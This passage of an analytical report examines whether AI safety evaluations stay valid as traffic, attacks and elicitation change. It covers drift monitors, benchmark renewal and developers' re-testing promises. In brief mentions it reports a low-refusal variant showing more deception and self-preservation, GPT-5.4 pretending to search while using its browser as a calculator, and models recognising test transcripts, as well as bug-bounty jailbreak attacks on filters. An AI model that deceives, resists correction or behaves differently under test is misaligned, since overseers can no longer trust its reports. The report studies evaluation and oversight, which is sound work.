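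The new risks can explain only part of the fall. They make up 21 of the 335 categories. Even if every model had fully complied with every prompt in those categories, the average score would have dropped by only about 0.045, with scores in the other categories unchanged. The rewritten prompts must also have lowered scores.

Leakage is another possible cause, since developers may have trained newer models to refuse the public 2024 prompts. But leakage is unlikely to explain the drop for Llama 3 8B, which Meta released in April 2024, three months before AIR-BENCH 2024. Its score still fell by 0.09, more than the average drop.

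To isolate the effect of age, a tester would need prompts from two periods, all written by the same method. The tester would come close by running the 2026 software on the 2024 laws and leaving the added appeal to authority out of both sets of prompts.

#### Two perfect scores

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.00 on every set because their companies' API filters blocked all the prompts before they reached the models. The scores measure the deployed systems on the day of the test and don't show how the models would have replied without the filters.

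A filter can also get a perfect score on this test by blocking too much. Some of the prompts asked for advice in heavily regulated industries, and several other models complied with these almost every time. A filter that blocks all of these prompts may also block many ordinary questions about money or health. The test included no harmless requests, so it can't measure how often this happens.

#### Other languages

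The comparison between languages is cleaner, because the prompts are translations of one another. Across the 12 models whose replies were judged on their own behaviour, the four-language average was 0.03 lower than the English score. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the largest gap, scoring 0.65 in English and 0.53 across all four languages, which means it averaged about 0.49 in the other three. Both DeepSeek models and GPT-4o scored slightly higher across all four languages than in English. Translation errors may account for some of these differences, since software both translated the prompts and checked the translations.

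### A harder test or a worse model?

The main drawback of new questions is that their scores can't be compared directly with old ones. Suppose model A handled 80% of harmful prompts safely on a 2025 test, and its successor, model B, handles 74% safely on the renewed test in 2026. Model B may be less safe than model A, or the new test may be harder.

One way to find out is to run model A on the 2026 test as well. If it scores 70%, the difference divides into two parts:

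$$\underbrace{74-80}_{-6\ \text{points}}=\underbrace{(70-80)}_{-10\ \text{(harder test)}}+\underbrace{(74-70)}_{+4\ \text{(safer model)}}$$

The published scores fell by six points, although the newer model is safer. Naphade's comparison in English measures how much of the change in scores comes from the harder test, for 14 models. "Harder" here covers any difference between the two test sets, including their age.

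This method requires access to model A, but companies withdraw old models. Evaluators can instead carry some prompts over from one version of the test to the next. Suppose 200 prompts appear in both versions, and model A handled 81% of them safely in 2025. If model B handles 85% safely in 2026, it is four points better on the shared prompts, which suggests that the new test is about ten points harder.

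The calculation is right only if the gap between the models is the same on shared prompts as on the rest. Shared prompts can also leak or go out of date, like any fixed questions. With only 200 of them, a four-point gap could easily be chance, and a tester would need roughly ten times as many to be reasonably confident of it.

LiveBench uses both methods. If an update replaces a sixth of the questions, the rest remain as shared items, but after six such updates none of the original questions would be left. Its makers also run up to 50 models on about 200 questions at each update. To keep the cost down, they list only about two versions per model family, so an older model can disappear from the results while people still use it. Ulurmak and Kurban recommend following a panel of fixed model versions over time, which would avoid this.

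Clear version numbers make such comparisons possible. Epoch AI, a research organisation, explains that each LiveBench release has a fixed set of tasks and scoring rules, so scores within a release are comparable. Inspect Evals' *LiveBench*, part of a UK government collection of tests, lets testers select a release by date. It also warns that updates may break the scoring code if they introduce a new type of task.

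### Do rankings survive new questions?

Someone choosing between two models may not need scores that are comparable across versions of a test, as long as the models stay in the same order each time the questions change. In *SSP-Bench*, Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil (2026) studied this with software that generates new tests of safety, factual accuracy, privacy and over-refusal (refusing harmless requests). For safety, it writes harmful requests based on documented AI incidents. Three small models respond to each candidate prompt, and their results guide the next batch. The software then selects the final prompts, favouring those on which models disagree.

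The researchers measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's τ, which is the share of all model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Like Spearman's correlation, τ runs from −1 to +1. Without ties, the share of pairs in the same order is (1 + τ)/2.

Model rankings were fairly stable when the software generated a test three separate times. On average, any two versions of the safety test put about 97% of pairs of models in the same order. The figure was 93% for over-refusal and 87% for factual accuracy, where most models had similar scores. It was 98% for privacy, but the versions of that test differed only in the invented personal details inserted into a fixed template.

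In another check, Deniz and colleagues replaced the three small guiding models with stronger ones, and the new safety test still ordered about 96% of pairs the same way as the original. None of these checks shows what happens a year later, when the incidents, the attacks and probably the model that writes the prompts have changed.

#### Old and new safety rankings

Agreement with an existing static benchmark, aiXamine, was much lower. The overall safety rankings from the two benchmarks had a τ of −0.016, meaning they put only about half of the model pairs in the same order, as unrelated rankings would. Of the 14 models in the paper's main table, Qwen3.5-27B ranked last on aiXamine and third on the new benchmark. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B handled 93.8% of the old tests safely but only 51.7% of the new prompts.

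Deniz and colleagues found a cause for this result other than the old scores having gone out of date. The old safety score is an average of nine tests. Seven check whether a model refuses harmful requests, and two check whether its text contains harmful language. Models that did well on the two language tests tended to do worse on the new prompts. The new test also measures refusal, so ranking the models by the seven refusal tests alone gives a fairer comparison. This raised τ to 0.67, which means about 83% of pairs were in the same order.

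In HELM Safety, another static benchmark, the overall average agreed with the new ranking slightly better (τ = 0.60) than the refusal tests alone did (0.51) on ten shared models, a difference of only two pairs of models out of 45. Deniz and colleagues argue that mixing different kinds of test causes the same trouble in HELM Safety, but these figures don't show that. For the same ten models, even aiXamine's mixed average had a τ of 0.47, so the near-zero result depends partly on which models the researchers compared.

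The old refusal tests still agree with the new test on only 83% of pairs, while the newly generated tests agree with one another on 97%. Some of that gap might come from ageing, and some might come from leakage, since the old questions are public. But the old and new tests also differ in how their makers wrote and selected the prompts, so the study can't be used to estimate how much of the gap is due to ageing.

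#### Selected prompts and real failure rates

The way these systems select prompts makes their scores a poor guide to how often a model fails in use. SSP-Bench gives most weight to separability. If p is the share of models that handle a prompt safely, its separability is

$$p(1-p).$$

A prompt that half of the models handle safely gets the maximum of 0.25, while one that 19 in 20 handle safely gets about 0.05. The software therefore tends to leave out prompts that nearly every model handles well, although such requests may be common in real use. The gap between the best and worst safety scores grew from 14 percentage points on the old benchmark to 48 on the new one. That makes models easier to rank, but Llama 3.3's 51.7% doesn't mean it would mishandle about half of the harmful requests from users.

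Other automated systems select prompts in similar ways. The software in *Automated Safety Benchmarking* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) can take as little as a week to produce a new safety test for models that read images. It looks for varied prompts that draw harmful replies from some models but not others. LiveSecBench keeps a generated prompt only if it has made a model misbehave, and later drops it if most models learn to handle it.

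If a benchmark always replaces its easiest prompts with harder ones, a frozen model's score will tend to fall even if people use the model the same way as before. The lower score is useful to a developer looking for weaknesses to fix. But an operator who wants to know whether last year's failure rate still holds needs prompts that match the current deployment distribution, including the easy ones.

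## Can live traffic show that an old result no longer holds?

Operators already have prompts that match current use, because people send them new ones every day. Running and scoring a full evaluation on those prompts is slow and expensive. It is cheaper to recalculate the old result for the current mix of requests, or to watch the system's scores for signs of change and run new tests only when those signs appear.

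### Reweighting an old test

Reweighting keeps the old prompts and replies but changes how much each one counts. Write p_test(x) for the share of the old test made up of inputs like x, and p_now(x) for their share of current traffic. If the test had n prompts, and z_i is 1 when the reply to prompt i was a failure and 0 otherwise, then

$$w(x)=\frac{p_{\text{now}}(x)}{p_{\text{test}}(x)},\qquad \text{estimated failure rate now}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}w(x_i)\,z_i .$$

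Statisticians call this importance weighting. If an operator sorts requests into groups, importance weighting gives the same answer as putting the groups' new shares into the failure-rate formula.

Munger's support condition also applies here, so every kind of input in current traffic must have appeared in the old test. Otherwise p_test(x) is zero and the weight is undefined. The method also assumes that the change is a covariate shift, meaning that a given input causes failures as often as it did before. A new filter or a stricter definition of harm would break that assumption, even if the model's weights were frozen.

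### Thirty adversarial prompts

Suppose a test had 3,000 prompts, 30 of them adversarial, and the model never failed. Reweighting the results gives a failure rate of zero for any mix of these prompts, because there are no failures to weight. But 30 successes can't rule out a fairly high failure rate on adversarial prompts.

If the true rate is p and the prompts are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in 30 attempts is (1 − p)^30. The highest rate that would still produce a clean result at least 5% of the time comes from

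$$(1-p)^{30}=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/30}\approx 0.095 .$$

A shortcut called the rule of three gives nearly the same answer. After n attempts without a failure, the 95% upper limit is about 3/n, which here is 3/30, or 10%.

When adversarial prompts make up 1% of traffic, a 10% failure rate on them adds 0.1 percentage points to the overall rate, or 1,000 failures per million requests. If their share grows to 10%, the same failure rate adds 1 point, or 10,000 failures per million. To put an upper limit of 0.1 points on that contribution at the 10% share, the testers would have needed to run about 300 adversarial prompts without a failure.

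Even the 10% limit assumes that the 30 prompts were a random sample of what attackers send. Testers would learn much less from thirty rewordings of one old jailbreak. If attackers now use a tactic that wasn't tested, the test gives no estimate for it. If that tactic reached 2% of traffic, it could add anywhere from zero to two percentage points to the failure rate. OpenAI added a similar caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publishing it: "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

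### Where the weights come from

Operators rarely know p_now(x) exactly. They can sort recent messages into groups and count them, but a new tactic may end up in an old group. They can also train a small model to tell old inputs from new ones and turn its confidence into weights, so that old inputs that look typical of current traffic get high weights.

This second approach can fail without any visible error. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) tried it on four safety classifiers, filters that score each message from 0 (safe) to 1 (unsafe). The weights came from the long lists of numbers that the classifiers compute for each message. For three of the four classifiers, the small model separated old messages from new ones perfectly. Every old message was therefore rated completely unlike current traffic, and all 300 received the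 minimum weight of 0.1. Equal weights don't change a result, so the reweighting had almost no effect.

Part of the separation was spurious. When Leong randomly split one set of harmless messages in two, the small model was 94% accurate at telling the halves apart on the messages it had trained on, but did hardly better than chance on other messages. For two of the classifiers, shortening the lists to 32 numbers made the weights vary again.

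A common check on uneven weights is the effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

In the 3,000-prompt example, raising the adversarial share from 1% to 10% gives each adversarial prompt a weight of 10 and every other prompt a weight of about 0.91. The effective size falls to about 1,650, which shows that the estimate now depends heavily on 30 prompts. But in Leong's failed cases the effective size was the maximum of 300. A high value is therefore reassuring only if the weights reflect a real comparison with current traffic.

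### Watching the scores

Many deployed systems already have a filter that scores every message, and an operator can check whether those scores still look normal. The operator first saves reference scores from a normal period. A monitor then keeps a sliding window of the most recent scores, often 100, dropping the oldest as each new one arrives.

To compare the two sets, Leong used the two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic. If F(s) is the share of scores at or below s, then

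$$D=\max_s\left|F_{\text{window}}(s)-F_{\text{reference}}(s)\right|.$$

For example, if 95% of the reference scores are at or below 0.3 but only 70% of the latest 100 are, D is at least 0.25. The monitor raises an alarm when D passes a threshold. Leong set the threshold by running the monitor on 50 streams of harmless messages, recording the largest D in each, and taking the 97th percentile of those values.

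The experiment paired each of the four classifiers with five kinds of shift: paraphrased harmful requests, requests rewritten in Singlish (Singapore's colloquial English), harmful passages placed in long texts, public jailbreaks, and requests with computer-generated suffixes. Each of the 800 runs began with 500 harmless prompts and then switched to 300 shifted ones. In 86.8% of runs, the monitor raised an alarm after the switch and raised none on a matching stream without the switch. With a window of 100, the average delay was about 40 inputs. The delay depended strongly on the classifier and the shift. Across both window sizes tested, it was 24 inputs for DeBERTa, a small classifier, on the jailbreaks and 94 for Meta's Llama Guard on Singlish.

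All 800 shifted streams eventually set off an alarm, so the other 13.2% of runs failed because of false alarms. Sensitivity was perfect because the streams changed abruptly, from entirely harmless messages to mostly harmful ones, which real traffic seldom does. Leong also did not establish that the jailbreaks were newer than the classifiers' training data. In addition, the software cut texts at 1,000 characters, which removed the harmful passage from two-thirds of the long ones.

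#### Small changes in a large stream

If a share m of messages changes and the rest stay the same, the KS gap can't exceed m except by chance. In the 3,000-prompt example, the adversarial share rises by nine percentage points, so the gap is at most 0.09. In one experiment, Leong's alarm thresholds were 0.19 and 0.29, depending on the number of reference scores. A monitor with those thresholds would probably miss a change that raised the upper limit on adversarial failures tenfold.

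A simulation in the same paper supports this. With a window of 100, the KS monitor caught the shift in at least 80% of streams only when about 20% of messages had changed. CUSUM, a method that adds up small deviations over time, detected a 4% change after about 930 messages. But on varied harmless traffic, its false alarm rate was 100% in one run and 6.6% in another, and Leong did not find out why.

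Varied traffic can also trigger false alarms in the KS monitor. Leong collected 3,768 harmless prompts from five sources, including general chat, creative writing and code, and ran them through DeBERTa. The false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%, with creative writing causing most of the increase. Recalibrating the threshold on representative traffic lowered the rate to 2.6%. An operator who calibrates the monitor on tidy test prompts may therefore get a false alarm when many users start writing stories.

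#### Changed scores and lost accuracy

An alarm means that the scores have changed, not necessarily that the filter has become less accurate. A wave of fraud attempts would raise the scores even if the filter recognised fraud as well as before. Conversely, a filter may give a new jailbreak the same low score as a harmless message, so the scores look normal while harmful requests get through. The monitor would also miss most concept drift, such as the closed helpline, because the messages and their scores stay the same.

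Anjidani, Tehrani and colleagues (2026) note in *TRACE* that shift monitors typically raise an alarm without explaining it. Someone has to examine the conversations to find out whether the failure rate has changed.

### Why labels are the bottleneck

Software can count and score millions of messages a day, but a person or another model has to label whether each reply was a failure. Serious failures are so rare that a useful sample must be very large.

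OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) forecasts that about 8.6 in every 100,000 replies from GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that series, would violate the company's harassment policy. At that rate, a random sample of 10,000 replies would contain no violations about 42% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the rate, a tester would need to label roughly 270,000 replies from each of the two periods being compared. At one minute per reply, labeling each period's sample would take 4,500 hours, or more than two years for one full-time reviewer.

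Developers use AI graders to label live traffic. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5 check the last reply in each of 1.3 million conversations for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Even a very accurate grader can distort the measured rate of a rare misbehaviour. If 8.6 replies in 100,000 are real violations, and the grader catches them all but also wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 acceptable replies, the measured rate is about 18.6 per 100,000. If real violations then double, the measured rate rises to about 27.2, an increase of only 46%.

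User complaints are an unreliable way to find failures, since OpenAI reports that its AI judges found some problems that users seemed not to notice. Labelling only suspicious conversations finds more failures for the same effort. OpenAI has described a tool called LASER that uses simple classifiers and reasoning models to choose which conversations to evaluate. But the share of failures is much higher among suspicious conversations than in all traffic. Testers can correct for this with importance weights if they know how likely they were to select each conversation.

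When labels are easy to get, they can reveal a change that matters. Xin and Abouelseoud (2026), in *Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching*, studied software that saves money by reusing an old answer when a new question is similar. They tested it on customer-support messages sent to Comcast and Amazon on Twitter, and inferred that an answer was reusable if the company had sent nearly identical replies. Among borderline matches for Comcast, the reusable share rose from 1.0% to 5.2% between the earlier and later periods. A checking model trained on the earlier messages did worse on the later ones than the same model without that training.

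A test that added up deviations from the old rate, label by label, detected the change at example 664 of 1,106. It gave no false alarm on Amazon's messages, where the share was stable. Xin and Abouelseoud ran the test on old data from only two companies, and the task did not involve safety. Their problem was also easier than the one most safety teams face, because detecting a rise from 1% to 5% takes far fewer labels than detecting a doubling from 8.6 in 100,000.

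### Published tests made from real conversations

Some developers turn labelled conversations into a fixed test. In 2025, OpenAI found that its models scored almost perfectly on its standard test of forbidden content, and introduced a harder set called Production Benchmarks. In its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the larger model gave acceptable replies to at least 96.7% of personal-data requests on the standard test, but 88.8% on the new one.

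OpenAI described these conversations as "representative of production data" in its GPT-5 system card. That is true of their form, since they are long and messy like real chats. However, the company built the set around cases that its models were handling badly, and the GPT-5.6 card warns that error rates on it do not represent average traffic. Figures that Williams and colleagues published for GPT-5.4 show how large the difference is:

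| Kind of content | Failures on the hard test | Failures per 100,000 real replies |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 |
| Violence | 16.9% | 13.7 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 4.6 |

The test's failure rate for harassment is about 330 times the rate in real use. Sexual content was the most common of the four types of failure in real use, but the third most common on the test. Neither GPT-5.4 nor its predecessor, GPT-5.2, had any extremism failures on the test, although the real rate rose from 0.8 per 100,000 for GPT-5.2 to 4.6 for GPT-5.4. The GPT-5.2 figure comes from only a handful of cases, so the size of the rise is uncertain.

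Filter developers build similar sets. Six of the nine test sets in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) come from the live traffic of a filter made by the security company Sangfor. They combine harmful messages that the filter let through with harmless ones that it wrongly flagged. Such a set can show whether an update fixed known mistakes, but not how common those mistakes are, because it contains only mistakes.

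### The same model on newer conversations

Williams and colleagues estimate real rates before a release by taking a random sample of recent conversations, removing the last reply from each, and having the new model write its own. This method, which they call deployment simulation, also makes the test harder to recognise. When asked to identify tests, GPT-5.2 flagged at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each kind of traditional evaluation, but only 5.4% of real conversations.

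The method can also isolate the effect of changing traffic. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 complete conversations from the winter of 2025–26, when people were using GPT-5.2, and others from March 2026. They used the same software and graders for both sets. Across the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the largest difference in rate between the sets was about 2.5-fold. This comes close to directly measuring how much an unchanged model's failure rate can move within a few months. The comparison is imperfect because the winter conversations also contained earlier replies by GPT-5.2, which may have affected what GPT-5.4 wrote next.

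Differences between the simulation and the real product caused larger errors. In the worst case, the researchers predicted that 1.7 times per 100,000 replies, GPT-5.4 would use its web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. The real figure was 35.2. They also compared their forecasts with the assumption that each rate would stay the same as for GPT-5.2. The simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 behaviours but no better on average. Where rates changed by at least half, it was closer in 8 of 11 cases. An old rate can therefore be a good forecast while conditions are stable, but operators most need a better forecast when something changes.

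By the time of GPT-5.6, simulations of the previous model, GPT-5.5, differed from its real rates by a median factor of only 1.2. But OpenAI could not fairly check the forecasts it had published for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed the simulation too much.

### Conversations that testers can't use

Privacy rules and technical limits leave many conversations out of these samples. Williams and colleagues used only ChatGPT conversations from people who allow OpenAI to train on their data. They excluded temporary chats, business accounts, API traffic and conversations with attached files. The GPT-5.6 forecast had similar limits. If a hospital runs a chatbot through the API, its patients' conversations do not affect the estimate. Reweighting can't correct for this omission unless the sample contains enough similar conversations.

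Researchers outside the company have even less data. Williams and colleagues used the public WildChat conversations to predict which of two models would misbehave more often. Their predictions were correct 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Very rare failures are hard to find even in a large sample. OpenAI simulated GPT-6 Astra on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, according to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*. By the rule of three, a failure that never appeared in those tasks could still occur in up to about 1 in 18,000. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues searched about 700,000 real conversations for new kinds of misbehaviour and found none. They calculated that this ruled out any new kind more common than about 3 in 100,000, provided their search would notice anything that occurred at least ten times. A catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations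 would probably not have appeared in the sample.

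## How often are released models tested again, and what do companies and laws promise?

Forecasts and drift alarms can suggest that an old safety result no longer holds, but only testing the released model again can confirm it. Whether anyone retests it depends mostly on voluntary frontier safety frameworks, in which developers describe how they will look for catastrophic risks and respond to them.

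In such a framework, a company may promise to run evaluations again after release, or it may instead promise to report, which it can do by repeating old results. Neither promise proves that a re-test happened. Proof requires two dated, published results for the same unchanged model. A company may publish a risk assessment of all its models twice a year even if it last tested some of them before release, so readers may wrongly infer that it tests every model twice a year.

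Anthropic's record is the easiest to trace because the company has published each version of its Responsible Scaling Policy since September 2023 and explained many of the changes. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), describes such frameworks as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

### Three months, then six

Anthropic (2026) reports on its policy updates page that in 2024 it finished a round of evaluations three days after a three-month deadline. Its teams had used the extra days to improve their elicitation, and the company thought this produced better results. In October 2024 it lengthened the interval between evaluations to six months to avoid "lower-quality, rushed elicitation". According to the policy's changelog, the shorter interval had pushed teams to test often instead of testing thoroughly and improving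 their methods.

A three-day overrun is weak evidence for doubling the interval, but the worry about rushed work was real. In the same review, Anthropic admitted that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques, including best-of-N, which takes the best of several attempts, and asking the model to reason in writing before it answers. A model that completes a dangerous task on 20% of single attempts will succeed at least once in five independent attempts 67% of the time, so a rushed test that allows only one attempt makes the model look safer than it is.

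### Better elicitation of the same weights

The revised policy called for a comprehensive assessment after either a fourfold rise in effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation. Effective compute combines the computing power used in training with the efficiency of the methods, so it can't rise for a frozen model. But better fine-tuning and elicitation can make a released model more dangerous than its original test suggested. Version 2.2, in force from May 2025, kept this rule and applied it to existing models as well as new ones, so the policy did promise re-testing.

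The rule makes sense because people keep finding ways to get more out of the same weights, such as better prompts, better tools, or more attempts. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviewed such techniques and found that most raised benchmark scores by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. Some of the techniques change the weights through fine-tuning. The developer of a closed model can control who fine-tunes it, but anyone can fine-tune a model whose weights are public.

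Anthropic counted the six months in calendar time because it had no good way to measure how much elicitation had improved. Calendar time is a crude substitute, since one half-year may bring nothing useful and the next may bring a technique that doubles a model's success rate. But outsiders can check whether a company has met a date more easily than they can check its private estimate of how much elicitation has improved.

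### A promise to report

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026 and was still the latest version listed on the policy's web page when the page was updated on 2 December (Anthropic, 2026).

Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all the models the company offers to the public and some that it uses only internally. For each model, the report must give the evaluations, their results and any other evidence the company considered. It must also describe the safeguards in place and how well they work.

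Version 3.4 does not require the evaluations to be new. It no longer includes the six-month rule for improved elicitation, and it lets Anthropic analyse similar models as a group if the company justifies the grouping. Anthropic promises "significant effort" to investigate the case for risk, but doesn't specify how much should go to older models. Between Risk Reports, it must publish an extra analysis only if a new model is significantly more capable or riskier than earlier ones. The discovery of a prompting technique that made a two-year-old model more dangerous would not trigger that requirement.

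An outside reviewer checks each year whether Anthropic has followed its procedures. The company could pass even if it restated every old result, as long as it published on time and covered the right models.

The policy is stricter about safeguards. When Anthropic describes a safeguard in a Risk Report, it must keep to that description or disclose noteworthy departures. Readers of successive reports should therefore learn if a filter has changed, but they may not learn whether an old model would now score higher on a test of weapons knowledge.

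The reports also take time to produce. Since July, each one has described the situation on a coverage date up to 30 days before publication. Anthropic made this change so it could be thorough without having to add last-minute developments. The report published on 14 August 2026 used all 30 days, with a coverage date of 15 July. As *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* points out, it did not cover Claude Opus 5, which came out after that date. If the next report appears six months later, readers will by then be relying on a description that is seven months old. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) remarks that a month's lag would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seems long.

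### Old and new results in the February 2026 report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from February, the first under the new policy, mixes old and new evidence. For biological weapons, it compares Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's most capable model, with the older Claude Sonnet 4. Opus 4.6 had the stronger protections that the company calls ASL-3, including filters that check conversations as they happen. Sonnet 4 had the lighter ASL-2 protections, without those filters.

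If a model had not taken a particular test, or another model had scored higher on it, Anthropic used the other model's result. The table lists five of the lines of evidence.

| Evidence | Listed for Opus 4.6 | Listed for Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Trial of planning to acquire a bioweapon | 63% (result for Opus 4) | 42% |
| Attempts by biosecurity experts to get help | Substantially increased risk in some steps (result for Opus 4) | Some improvement, not enough to increase harm |
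| First long virology task | 0.89 (result for Sonnet 4.5) | 0.76 (result for Haiku 4.5) |
| Second long virology task | 0.912 | 0.635 |
| Virology questions with images | 0.483 | 0.397 (result for Sonnet 3.7) |

In the planning trial, Anthropic used the result of a weaker model, Opus 4, because it had not run the trial on Opus 4.6. This is less cautious than substituting a higher score. Participants had two days to draft a plan. Those with only the internet scored 25%, while those with Opus 4 scored 63%, plus or minus 13 points. That was 2.53 times the control group's score, and Anthropic's threshold for concern was 2.8 times, or a score of 70%. The threshold is within the margin of error even for Opus 4, so this result can't show that Opus 4.6 was below it.

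This mattered little because Opus 4.6 already had the stronger protections. Anthropic says it saves these expensive trials for models that might qualify for the lighter protections.

Sonnet 4 did have the lighter protections, partly justified by its score of 42% in the trial Anthropic ran before releasing the model in May 2025. That score was 28 points below the threshold, so elicitation could improve somewhat without the model crossing it. The February report contains no newer trial, so it doesn't show how far nine months of better prompts and tools had narrowed the gap. The margin was much narrower on the first virology task, where Haiku 4.5, which also had only the lighter protections, scored 0.76 against a threshold of 0.8. A modest gain from better elicitation could have raised its score above that threshold, although Anthropic does not decide a model's protections from a single test.

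#### Tests of two variants

The report also contains new tests of two variants whose alignment results Anthropic had not published before. One was Claude Gov, a version of Sonnet 4.5 for US national security customers. The other was a version of Opus that Anthropic had trained to refuse less often, so that refusals would not interfere with measuring dangerous abilities.

Claude Gov went along with misuse more often than the standard model, in some cases more than Anthropic had intended, but showed little or no change in deception or sabotage. The low-refusal version showed modest increases on several measures, including deception and self-preservation, though all stayed within the range of recent Claude models. Without these results, a customer might assume that the standard model's results also hold for a lightly modified version.

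However, they are first published tests, and the modified models have different weights from the originals. According to a footnote, Anthropic had assessed the low-refusal version once before, with similar findings. That is evidence of a repeated test, but without the earlier scores or the date of either test, readers can't tell how much time passed or how closely the results agreed.

#### Continual attacks on the filters

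Anthropic has tested its filters much more often than its old models. Since May 2025, an average of more than 100 outside hackers a month have tried to get past the filters in its bug bounty programme, which pays for reports of weaknesses. They try to get useful answers to eight harmful biology questions, and a new universal jailbreak can earn up to $45,000. The company also sends identical prompts to its own platform and to the Amazon and Google clouds to check that the filters block the same content on each.

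Anthropic made a forecast about safety after release and later checked it, which is rare. In 2025, it predicted that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available on at most one day in every five to ten. By February 2026, it knew of no such jailbreaks since the programme began, but it had taken longer than it hoped to fix the jailbreaks that hackers and other testers reported privately.

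In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had finished building an automated system for attacking its filters. It had compared the system with bug bounties that ran between 20 April and 11 September, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. Concentrating on filters is reasonable for a model that people can only reach through the developer's servers, since an attacker has to get past the filter first, but it would not help if someone stole the weights.

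### The August 2026 report

Anthropic published its second Risk Report within the promised six months. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company had found that its biological weapons filters had not run on 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months. In the report, it therefore lowered the safety verdict it had given in February.

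That verdict became wrong because the February assessment had assumed that the filters were running wherever they should have been, not because any model's weights had changed. Sending the same prompts to several platforms can show that a filter has failed on one of them, but it can't find a gap on a route the test leaves out. Anthropic found and published the error, which is a good argument for regular reporting, even without new tests of the models.

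The August report also shows why repeating an old test may not help. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes a passage in which Anthropic wrote that it was less confident about Model 2, an unreleased internal model, than it had been in earlier assessments, and that its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". If a model already gets nearly everything right on a test, rerunning the test with better elicitation can't reveal much improvement.

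METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed Anthropic's February judgement that Opus 4.6 was far from automating AI research. Most of the relevant tests were already saturated, so the judgement rested mainly on a survey of 16 Anthropic employees, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). On one internal test, Anthropic would have ruled out the ability to do an entry-level researcher's work if the model had scored below 0.6, but it scored 0.613.

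Anthropic asked 16 employees whether better tools could turn Opus 4.6 into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, and none thought so. Their answer applied only to those three months, although Anthropic didn't describe it as expiring. By the summer, the survey no longer covered what people could do with the same weights. Repeating it would not have been a clean re-test, because employees who had since used stronger models might have judged Opus 4.6 differently.

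The misalignment section of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) gives about one page in total to older models, meaning all those other than Model 2 and Mythos 5. That may be enough if the older models are clearly weaker and have similar safeguards. Anthropic doesn't automatically apply evidence about one model to another. In its *2025 pilot risk report* (2025), the company applied its evidence about Claude Opus 4 to the closely related Opus 4.1 under stated conditions, but not to Sonnet 4.5 or Haiku 4.5.

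### Do outsiders test old models again?

Outside reviewers often check a company's reasoning without running new tests. For METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they based only on Anthropic's written report and describe as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but made no redactions. A review like this can reveal a gap in an argument but not whether a model tested in 2025 would give the same result now.

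Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that a METR team had since begun to receive more access, similar to that of employees, and that METR would publish its risk assessments. The team could use this access to test older models, but the announcement does not commit anyone to doing so.

Evaluators retest old models when they need a comparison. When METR moved to a larger set of tasks in January 2026, it ran a group of older models on the new set to place them on the same scale as newer ones. The UK AI Security Institute and its US counterpart have tested successive versions of Anthropic's filters. These tests are useful, but the safeguard they measure changes from one test to the next.

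Developers also rerun old models as baselines for new ones. OpenAI recomputed GPT-5's failure rates after changing its graders, and it ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from two different periods. But developers report baselines to show how much the new model has improved, and seldom to say whether the old model, which people may still be using, remains acceptable.

### What other developers promise

Four other developers published frameworks in 2025 that differ in how they treat a model that hasn't changed. The table compares them with two versions of Anthropic's framework.

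| Developer and version | What leads to a test or report | Fixed interval | Does it cover an unchanged model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (May 2025) | Large rise in effective compute, or improved elicitation | Six months | Yes, with new tests |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Scheduled report, or a significantly more capable or riskier model | Three to six months, for reports | Yes, but old results are allowed |
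| OpenAI (April 2025) | New frontier model, large gain in ability, or major change in deployment | None | Only if its deployment changes enough |
| Google DeepMind (February 2025) | Regular tests of its most powerful models for early warning signs | No number given | Not clearly |
| Microsoft (February 2025) | Stages of development, then progress in fine-tuning and tools | Six months | Yes, while it remains within the framework's scope |
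| Amazon (February 2025) | New frontier model, or a major update that could increase its abilities | None | No |

Microsoft's promise is the closest to Anthropic's old one, since both require new tests on a schedule and for the same reason. In May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test after every three months of fine-tuning progress, but the February 2025 version of its framework gives no interval.

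OpenAI's rule covers some important changes to a deployed system, such as releasing a model's weights or letting customers fine-tune it. The earlier assessment may no longer apply after such a change, even though the original weights are the same. The rule doesn't clearly cover changes in what users ask or how attackers work. Amazon's rule applies only when the company changes the model, so an unchanged model could stay in service indefinitely without another test.

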